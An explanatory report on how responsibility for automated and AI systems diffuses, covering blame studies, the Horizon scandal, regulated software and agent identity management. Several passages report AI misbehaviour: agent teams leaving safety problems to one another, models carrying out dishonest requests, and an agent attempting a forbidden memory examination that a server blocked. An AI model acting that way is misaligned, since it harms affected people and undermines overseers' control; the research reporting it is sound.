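In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). In the invoice case, one firm built the model and a consultant wrote the agent's instructions. The IT department let the agent edit supplier records, and a finance manager decided that phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details took too long. Each can truthfully say the loss would not have happened without the others.

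Nissenbaum saw other obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable and blame "the computer", and software makers claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm even if nobody can prove negligence.

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for things they could foresee and control. Because the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict what it will do, Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for it. An RPA bot leaves no such gap, because it does only what somebody programmed. An AI agent might leave one, though the company can still be held responsible for choosing to give an unpredictable system access to its bank account. That is a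 reason for the company to pay, but it is less helpful for identifying an employee who did something wrong.

Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" (2019) compares a person's role in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. For example, a company might sack a reviewer for approving a faulty $40,000 payment, even if the reviewer had approved 300 other payments that afternoon.

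These ideas affect scrutiny differently. If many people contributed, a patient investigator can trace who did what and divide the responsibility. If Matthias is right about a case, the investigator may find no culpable person, but can still find the fault and get it repaired. A crumple zone is worse because the investigation can stop once the company concludes that its reviewer was careless, while the agent goes on accepting bank details by email.

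Accountability diffusion is the spreading of responsibility until no one acts on a problem or answers for it. It can result from many hands or from a responsibility gap. A crumple zone instead concentrates the blame on a person who could do little about the problem.

### Whether people blame software less

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, offers the most direct support for the chain. It reports eight studies in which people read about gender discrimination in hiring. The studies had over 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States, according to the blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. In one study, more than 150 technology workers in Norway reacted the same way,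 including those who reported knowing more about AI.

Bigman and colleagues' explanation is that machines do not seem to have a motive to be prejudiced. That fits another of their results, in which people were more outraged at a hiring algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. Participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm caused the discrimination. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the chain's second link, since a company that expects to escape liability has less reason to look for errors. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

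The result probably doesn't carry over to invoices, because a supplier who gets paid late rarely suspects prejudice. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to people and machines across dozens of scenarios and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Their participants tended to be harsher on the machine when the harm was an accident. People might therefore forgive a clerk more readily than a bot for paying a bill twice by mistake, but less readily for stealing. Most errors in accounts payable are honest ones, so software could well draw more blame than staff there.

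Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found that the blame a machine receives also depends on whether a human made a mistake too. They described a car that killed a pedestrian while a primary driver shared control with a secondary driver, who could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some versions, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly took over. Only the secondary driver had made a mistake, and people blamed it more, whether it was human or machine. In other versions, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, and when one was a human and the other a machine, people reduced the machine's share of the blame.

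These participants excused a machine only when they could blame a person who had also failed. If the same holds for invoices, a bot working alone would get the full blame for a bad payment, and adding a human reviewer would take some of that blame away. The reviewer is meant to increase scrutiny of the bot, but after an error, having one might reduce it.

One of the crashes behind the study followed a similar pattern. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Awad and colleagues, the car detected too late that it should brake and then failed to do so, and the back-up driver also braked too late. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the back-up driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

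Beckers and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency even when people could see it was unfair. According to PAVE's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, their participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognized that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This comes close to demonstrating the moral crumple zone in a laboratory.

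Iyad Rahwan, who worked with Awad on the car study, discussed its policy implications in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. He argued that if the public and perhaps the courts tend to absolve the technology, governments might need to regulate its safety from the top down to correct the public's under-reaction. His argument assumes that blame normally keeps manufacturers careful, which the experiment did not test. It also implies that regulators can act without waiting for public anger, roughly as the inspectors general did when they audited service accounts and bots. Most of their findings concerned missed reviews and old passwords, which had not been in the news.

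Delegating to a machine can also make people less honest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine that would report for them, the share fell to about 75 percent. Between 12 and 16 percent stayed honest when they only set the machine a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, which let them profit from cheating without having to ask for it.

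The same research did not consistently find that participants who wrote their instructions in ordinary language asked for more cheating from a machine than from a human agent. But language models were far more likely than people to carry out a fully dishonest request, and added safeguards usually reduced this without eliminating it. A clerk who balks at an improper payment is an informal check on the manager, much like the reluctant fraud examiners in Michigan, and a company that automates the job may lose this check without noticing.

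### From blame to investigation: the Horizon case

From the late 1990s, the British Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system developed by the technology company Fujitsu. Most of these branches were run by self-employed operators called subpostmasters, who regularly counted the cash and stock and compared the total with the figure on the screen. If the count was lower, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall.

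A shortfall can mean that money is missing or that the figure on the screen is wrong. Horizon sometimes produced wrong figures. One bug froze the screen while an operator was confirming a delivery of cash, and each further press of the "enter" key silently recorded the delivery again. The Post Office tried to hold an operator in Dalmellington, Scotland, responsible for a £24,000 discrepancy that this bug created. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the operator knowing.

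The Post Office mostly investigated the operators. It could also bring its own prosecutions, so the organization that claimed to have lost the money often decided who went to court over it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there had been 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996, so the average rose from about eight a year to more than 50.

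An increase like that should have made someone ask whether the new system was at fault. A better accounting system would also catch more thieves, so the figures alone could not show which was the cause. But the Post Office could have found out by taking a sample of shortfalls and using other records to reconstruct the accounts.

Even a mostly reliable system could produce so many false accusations. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 10,000 branches. Each month, one in 2,000 shows a shortfall because of a software fault and another one in 2,000 because of theft. The software is right about 99.95 percent of the branches, but it produces five false shortfalls a month alongside five real ones, so half of the accused are innocent. The Post Office looked only at branches with a shortfall, and among those the software's overall reliability was little help in judging who was guilty.

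The subpostmasters fit Elish's idea closely, since they were the nearest people to a system they could neither inspect nor repair. But the Post Office had money and a reputation to protect, so people's instinct to forgive computers was not the only reason the subpostmasters were blamed. The news site DIGIT reported that the government attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence. Concealment prolonged Robodebt too. Horizon is therefore weak evidence about the psychology of blame, but much stronger evidence for the chain's second link, because for years the operators were blamed and most of the investigating focused on them.

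The High Court eventually blamed the software, ruling in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. In May 2024, Parliament quashed convictions by statute, a very unusual step. Consequences for individuals have been slower. The Post Office's former general counsel, who led its court case against the subpostmasters, was only facing referral to a disciplinary body in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026).

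The Post Office has not fully applied the lesson to its other software either. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the program was wrong and the disks were corrupted (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The government has agreed to compensate people affected by Capture. But the Post Office opposed the first Capture appeal and was still being criticized for its objections in June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, 2026).

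### From investigation to rules: the presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Criminal courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the government explained in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant who disputes a computer's figure therefore has to produce some evidence of a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that subpostmasters needed.

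The rule used to be the reverse, because section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Parliament repealed the section through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was spreading through the Post Office's branches.

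The repeal followed a recommendation from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The Commission thought the old test impractical for complex systems, and it relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by incorrect input. But Horizon's worst bugs were not caused by incorrect input, and they were not immediately detectable because they produced believable totals. Bainbridge had this sort of failure in mind when she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

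Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters, because courts had accepted fairly weak proof under it. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords was satisfied by a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. The Post Office could have called a witness from Fujitsu to say the same about Horizon, though section 69 would still have given the defense a chance to question that witness about known faults.

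The government's call for evidence on the presumption ran from January to April 15, 2025. One idea was to distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence specifically generated by software. Almost a year later the government had not announced an outcome, and Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, told the Lords that the government had had "long enough to look at this".

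By then Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, had proposed abolishing the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. The law reform charity JUSTICE supported an early version in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Under the version the Lords debated on March 10, 2026, computer evidence would be admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This was milder than section 69 because a prosecutor would not have to prove anything about a computer whose output nobody disputed.

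Conservative and Liberal Democrat speakers supported removing the presumption. The minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but said changing the rules would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. He also cited a letter in which the minister had written that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt.

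On May 1, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer had worked correctly (*Minutes*, 2026). It approved draft amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The amendments are meant to promote compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence, so they would not change the presumption. The committee signed a new set of rules at its June 12 meeting, but the minutes do not record what happened to the computer-evidence amendments. Parliament had meanwhile passed the bill, and the presumption was still law in mid-2026.

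This fits poorly with the last step of the argument. Few software failures have attracted as much blame as Horizon, yet the legal rule that protected it had not changed six and a half years after the High Court's ruling. Parliament had relaxed the law in 1999 without a scandal, when section 69 seemed too much trouble to apply. The burden of checking appears to have mattered more than blame on both occasions. US rule-makers are moving cautiously too. In May 2026, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held back a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for further study.

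### Teams of AI agents that leave safety to each other

Responsibility can also be shared so widely that nobody acts on a problem, even when nobody is trying to avoid blame. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this among AI agents. They compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, using five models from the AI company Anthropic.

In the main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals were incompatible by design, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of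 them with sepsis. To meet the detection goal, the program had to treat at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated nobody else.

In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. Teams usually built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

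Srinivasan and colleagues then looked for the reason in the agents' transcripts. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents explained the harm away or left it to another agent. Once the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, most of the gap between teams and single agents disappeared.

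They also tried several ways of organizing the teams differently:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovery and fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24 points | 84% |
| Give everyone a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Name one coder as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
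| Safety lead and safety document together | 32 points | 62% |

The gains are averages across five models, and the safety lead alone worked unevenly on two of them. Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably. Unlike the lead, the document seems to have made each coder more cautious without making anyone test the whole program.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Similarly, Skitka found that two students at the simulator caught no more of the computer's errors than one. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and should fix any problem they saw, did not reliably close the gap either. The safety lead had much the same permission to fix problems, but only one agent had that job.

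These results call for caution. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models tested, labeled the transcripts knowing how each run had turned out, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The statistical analysis shows that testing and fixing were correlated with safer programs, but it does not prove that they caused the whole improvement. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams again did worse, but by only 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other models. Diffusion of responsibility explained that gap less clearly.

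The agents in these experiments faced no threat of blame. They mostly stuck to the work the manager had assigned them, which is what a company usually wants. If a company splits its invoice work among three agents, one might read the bill, another match it to an order and the third release the money, without any of them checking that the supplier's new bank details are genuine. Assigning one agent to check the whole payment could help. But that agent still could not compensate a supplier or give evidence to an inquiry, so the company would also need to make a person responsible. Many companies cannot say who is responsible for the agents they already run.

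## Where software is checked more closely than people

In a few industries, companies have to know who is responsible for their software, and they test it in ways nobody could test an employee. Aircraft makers, large banks and stockbrokers are the strongest evidence against the claim that organizations check software less than staff.

Software is also easier to check than people. A company that wants to know how its invoice bot would handle a new rule can run it overnight on 10,000 old invoices, log every step, fix the mistakes and run the same invoices again. A clerk would need weeks for the first batch and would remember some of the answers in the second. The company can also change one detail of an invoice and see whether the bot's decision changes, whereas a clerk can only guess what they would have done. AI agents lack part of this advantage because they may treat the same invoice differently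 each time, but the company can still run an agent a thousand times and count the errors.

### Aircraft software and pilots

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA in 2011, as a way of showing that aircraft software is fit to fly. Engineers first assess what would happen if the software failed. If a failure could cause a crash, the software has to meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of them.

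Testers of such software must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the code allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, they need at least three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false. Developers have to trace the code to written requirements and remove any code that no longer serves a requirement.

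Once the aircraft is in service, the software gets much less attention. Manufacturers and airlines must report certain faults, and changes need approval, but nobody re-examines unchanged code every year. A US airline captain usually needs 1,500 hours of flying to qualify, and then continues to face regular simulator tests, random drug and alcohol tests, and a medical examination every year, or every six months from the age of 40. A second pilot also watches the captain on every flight.

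Aviation software undergoes a harder examination than pilots do before use, but pilots undergo more checks afterwards. That difference is sensible, because pilots can develop problems such as failing eyesight that software doesn't. Aviation is still a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the claim that organizations scrutinize automated systems less than human staff is only about what happens after release.

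After an accident, investigators examine both the software and the crew. Regulators can then order a repair to every aircraft of the same type, but they don't always start with the software. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. After the first, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual, and the software stayed in service. The agency grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, in March 2019.

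### Bank models and loan officers

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating which borrowers will repay. From 2011 to April 2026, the main US guidance on checking such models was a document known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators then jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under the new guidance, a bank's developers state what a model is for and test whether it performs as intended, for example on data they did not use to build it. The bank then validates the model, usually before first use, by examining its assumptions and comparing its outputs with what happened. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. While the model is in use, the bank monitors whether it still works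 as customers and markets change. If the predictions become too inaccurate, the bank considers adjusting or rebuilding the model.

Loan officers are subject to some comparable checks. Banks typically limit how much an officer can approve alone, and reviewers reread a sample of the files. But an officer's judgment is much harder to measure than a model's. Suppose an officer approves 200 loans a year and 2 percent of them normally default. The bank expects four defaults, but an officer of average skill will have six or more in about one year out of five by chance. If a model approves 50,000 loans and the default rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, the bank sees about 500 extra defaults, far too many to be explained by chance.

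Credit models are a better counterexample than aircraft because the software gets closer scrutiny than the person even after release. However, the guidance covers only some of a bank's software. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as a bank's invoice bot. They also exclude generative and agentic AI systems as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced a plan to request information about banks' use of such AI.

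The guidance is also weaker than the 2011 version, in which regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year. Regulators now let the frequency vary, and they say they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### Automated trading and Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset financial limit. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

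The rule also covers orders from human traders, so it does not by itself put software under closer scrutiny. Traders also have to pass a qualifying exam, and since 2017 the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms have had to pass one too. It is unusual for a regulator to test the people behind the software.

Knight Capital was subject to the market access rule when its software failed on August 1, 2012. The firm accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to code Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

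Knight's order router, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, kept sending child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer stop when a parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

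In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Between about 8:01 on the morning of the launch and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and its staff did not usually read them, so nobody acted.

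When trading began, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff saw the positions building up, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits and was not connected to a control that could stop the orders. While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

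The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule because it had no adequate check on orders leaving the router and no automatic limit for the firm as a whole. In its initial review of its controls, Knight mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the yearly certification in March. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and he did not notice the difference.

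Knight had done most of what the rule required. A second look at the installation would have taken a few minutes. The aviation standard would also have required Knight to remove the Power Peg code, or to show that nothing could activate it by accident.

Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. The risk of such a loss was therefore a much stronger reason for care than the likely fine, but it was still not enough to prevent the loss.

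### When people judge software more harshly

People can also be less forgiving of software than of each other even when no rule requires it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies with 2,367 participants. Some participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, and others predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

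In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the model's forecasts, human forecasts, both or neither, along with the correct answers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. The human forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the student task and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task, so everyone was better off choosing the model.

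People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Among those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better, yet they were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not seen it perform. This also happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so it was more than pride. The confidence ratings from the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how unevenly people learned from mistakes:

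| Forecasts participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors clearly reduced confidence in the model. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes this expectation as a reason they treat any error as proof that the system is inadequate. Expectations were high in the larger airline study, where people who had seen no forecasts thought the model would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. This can't be the full explanation, though, because seeing the model's errors put off even people who still thought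 it more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Of that group, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent if they had.

Logg and colleagues, whose results seemed to point the other way, measured how far people moved toward advice. They divided the change in a person's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, so a score of 0 means the person ignored the advice and 1 means they accepted it fully. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. The average score was 0.45 among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if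 they thought it came from other people.

In another experiment, 88 percent of people based their bonus on an algorithm's estimate when the alternative was another participant's, and 66 percent did so when the alternative was their own. The exception was a group of 70 national security professionals with forecasting experience, who gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The people in Logg's experiments never saw how well the algorithm had performed, and the people in Dietvorst's studies also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. Later work adds that the task matters. Jackson Lu and colleagues combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu says people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the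 decision does not need to be tailored to an individual. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) says ethical concerns also make people more reluctant, particularly when the stakes are high.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) examined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a small average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think this aversion depends strongly on context and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* reports that, in an experiment on investment funds, about as many people leaned toward algorithms as away from them.

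This research suggests that people would feel little hostility toward the invoice bot, because paying bills is impersonal work that they expect a machine to do well. Aversion could still lead to closer checks after a mistake, but someone has to see the mistake first. Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after every forecast, while a supervisor who never compares the bot's payments with the purchase orders gets no such feedback. The studies also measured whether people would use a model, not whether they would check it, and a manager who loses faith in a bot may stop using it rather than check it more closely.

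### Whether software has to explain itself better than people do

Philosophers have argued about a related double standard, in which critics demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out that human reasoning is also hidden. People often misunderstand their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's income when she was actually swayed by his good clothes.

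We normally accept a few sentences of reasons from an official and don't ask how the official's brain works. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to the same kind of explanation for an algorithm's decisions, but they argue that some proposals go too far by demanding access to its internal workings. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that suggests one cause of the double standard is people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people make decisions.

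In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be no more transparent than AI but denies that both should therefore be held to the same standard. Human minds are opaque in a stable way that varies little from person to person, and we have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly, and their developers build them from different data for different purposes. A bank has a fair idea of the prejudices a new loan officer might bring, but a new model could discriminate in a way that nobody has thought to look for. Hill would apply the higher standard to people as well if their hidden reasoning were as varied and dangerous as that of AI.

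*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions can threaten a person's autonomy whether a human or a machine makes them, which is a reason to demand transparency from both. The dispute remains open in medicine, where *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 papers on AI that supports clinical decisions. In 27, the authors held that explainability was not an ethical requirement, at least in some contexts, and in the other 17 they held that it was.

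Both sides have a point, because explanations have more than one use. A rejected borrower who wants to appeal needs reasons, and it seems fair to expect the same kind from a person and a program. Engineers repairing the program need more detail. At Knight, "the router did not register that the orders were complete" would have been a good reason by human standards, but it would not have led anyone to the eighth server.

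This debate is mostly about what regulators should demand, so it is poor evidence of how closely organizations actually check their software. Zerilli and colleagues note that traditional algorithms did not have the same transparency problem, because developers wrote the rules by hand. GSA's bots also ran on hand-written rules, but their custodians never got to see the logs.

### What closely checked software has in common

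People usually notice quickly when software fails in an aircraft or on a stock exchange. A bad credit model takes longer to detect, but the unpaid loans eventually appear in the bank's accounts. In all three industries, rules or guidance also make particular people or companies responsible for the software, and an outside authority can intervene if they neglect it. The invoice bot's errors, by contrast, can look like ordinary corrections, its developer may have left, and no regulator asks about it.

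These industries are heavily regulated, which makes it hard to tell from them alone which condition matters most. Robodebt is a useful test because it lacked mainly one of the three conditions, an outsider with the power to stop it. The wrong debts were public knowledge from late 2016, and it was clear which department ran the scheme. But the ombudsman could only make recommendations, and tribunal members could overturn debts only in the cases they heard. The scheme continued for another three years, so visible harm and a known owner were not enough.

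Knight was regulated and had a great deal of its own money at stake, but no one seems to have been responsible for the details that mattered. The chief executive had signed off on the controls as a whole. Nobody had the job of reading the 97 emails, checking the installation on the eighth server, or deciding what to do about code the firm had retired in 2003.

The change in US banking guidance could become a better test of outside enforcement, because regulators have eased their pressure while the banks and their credit models have stayed the same. If large banks keep validating those models as thoroughly as they did under the 2011 guidance, their main reason was probably fear of losing money on bad loans, whereas a drop in validation would mean the regulators mattered more.

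## Who owns AI agents and what they are allowed to access

A company can create a gap in responsibility like Knight Capital's when it deploys an AI agent and chooses which account the agent will use. That choice determines whose name appears in the records, what the agent can open and how the company can stop it.

### Three accounts an agent could use

Suppose the invoice agent has to read bills, look up purchase orders and release payments. The company could let the agent sign in as Maria, an accounts payable clerk, put it on a service account that several older programs share, or create a separate identity for it.

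| | Maria's login | Shared service account | Identity of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Show Maria, whether she or the agent acted | Show the account, but not which program used it | Show the agent, and can also show the person it acted for |
| Limits on access | Everything Maria can open | Everything that any program on the account needs | Only what the agent's task needs, if somebody works that out |
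| Switching it off | May lock Maria out too | May stop every program on the account | Stops only the agent |
| When the person in charge leaves | The agent stops when the company closes Maria's account | Nothing happens | Somebody has to appoint a new owner |

Lending the agent Maria's login is the quickest option, and people often give agents their own work credentials, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists. If the agent then pays a bill twice, the log shows that Maria did. She can deny it, but the company has no record showing whether she or the agent made the payments. Borrowed logins can also defeat the rule that nobody both enters and approves a bill. If Maria and her manager each lend a login to the same agent, it can do both, and the log will show two people.

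One advantage of a borrowed login is that the ordinary exit process covers it, because closing Maria's account also cuts off the agent. The payments stop too, so somebody will soon ask what the agent was doing.

A shared service account is riskier with an agent than with a bot. An invoice bot whose account can change suppliers' bank details won't do so if its script has no such step, but an agent using the same account might after reading a fraudulent email. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) adds that each agent sharing a password increases the number of systems exposed if it is stolen. Okta, whose own service account was stolen in 2023, sells a product for managing agents' access.

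Okta also built a lab demonstration that records the agent's identity together with a person's. A security analyst signs in with a second proof of identity and asks an agent to investigate a server. The agent exchanges that sign-in for a token, a digital pass that names both the analyst and the agent. A separate access system checks whether this agent may enter this class of server. It then issues a certificate for that session only and creates a temporary account on the server, which it deletes afterwards. The whole process took 37 seconds, and the agent never held a password that a thief could read.

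The server limited the agent to reading, whatever the model attempted. In tests, the model reliably refused to open the file that stores password data. But after a few attempts, it complied with a request to examine a program's memory, which the rules also prohibited, and the server blocked the action. Okta was promoting its own product, so the demonstration is evidence that the method can work, not that customers use it.

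Giving an agent a separate identity does not show whether a payment it makes is legitimate. An agent with permission to pay suppliers can pay a fraudulent supplier without exceeding its permissions.

### What organizations report

The most detailed figures on agents' accounts come from a survey that Baron (2026) led for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry body. In January 2026, 228 IT and security professionals answered it online. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

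Forty-three percent of organizations used a shared or generic service account for agents, and 31 percent let agents work under a human user's identity. But 52 percent used an application or workload identity, which a company issues to a piece of software, and 36 percent gave agents dedicated identities. Twelve percent were unsure. Respondents could choose several answers, so the figures total 174 percent. The 43 percent is the share of organizations with at least some agents on shared accounts, and the share of agents on those accounts could be much lower or higher. A count of organizations therefore doesn't support Baron's heading for this finding, that most agents "borrow" an identity.

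The survey also found that 68 percent of respondents could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human*, left out "very", although the 68 percent would presumably include anyone who could tell them apart fairly well. Sixty-nine percent agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever initiated them, but only 25 percent agreed strongly.

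The answers about access are more worrying. Only 18 percent of organizations typically based an agent's access on permissions set for the agent itself, while 23 percent used the permissions of the person making the request. Nearly three-quarters agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, though most of those agreed only "somewhat", and people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

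The results were better for replacing agents' credentials. Thirty-seven percent of respondents did so at least weekly, some of them for every use, which is far better than USCIS's record with its service accounts. But 33 percent did not know how often they replaced them.

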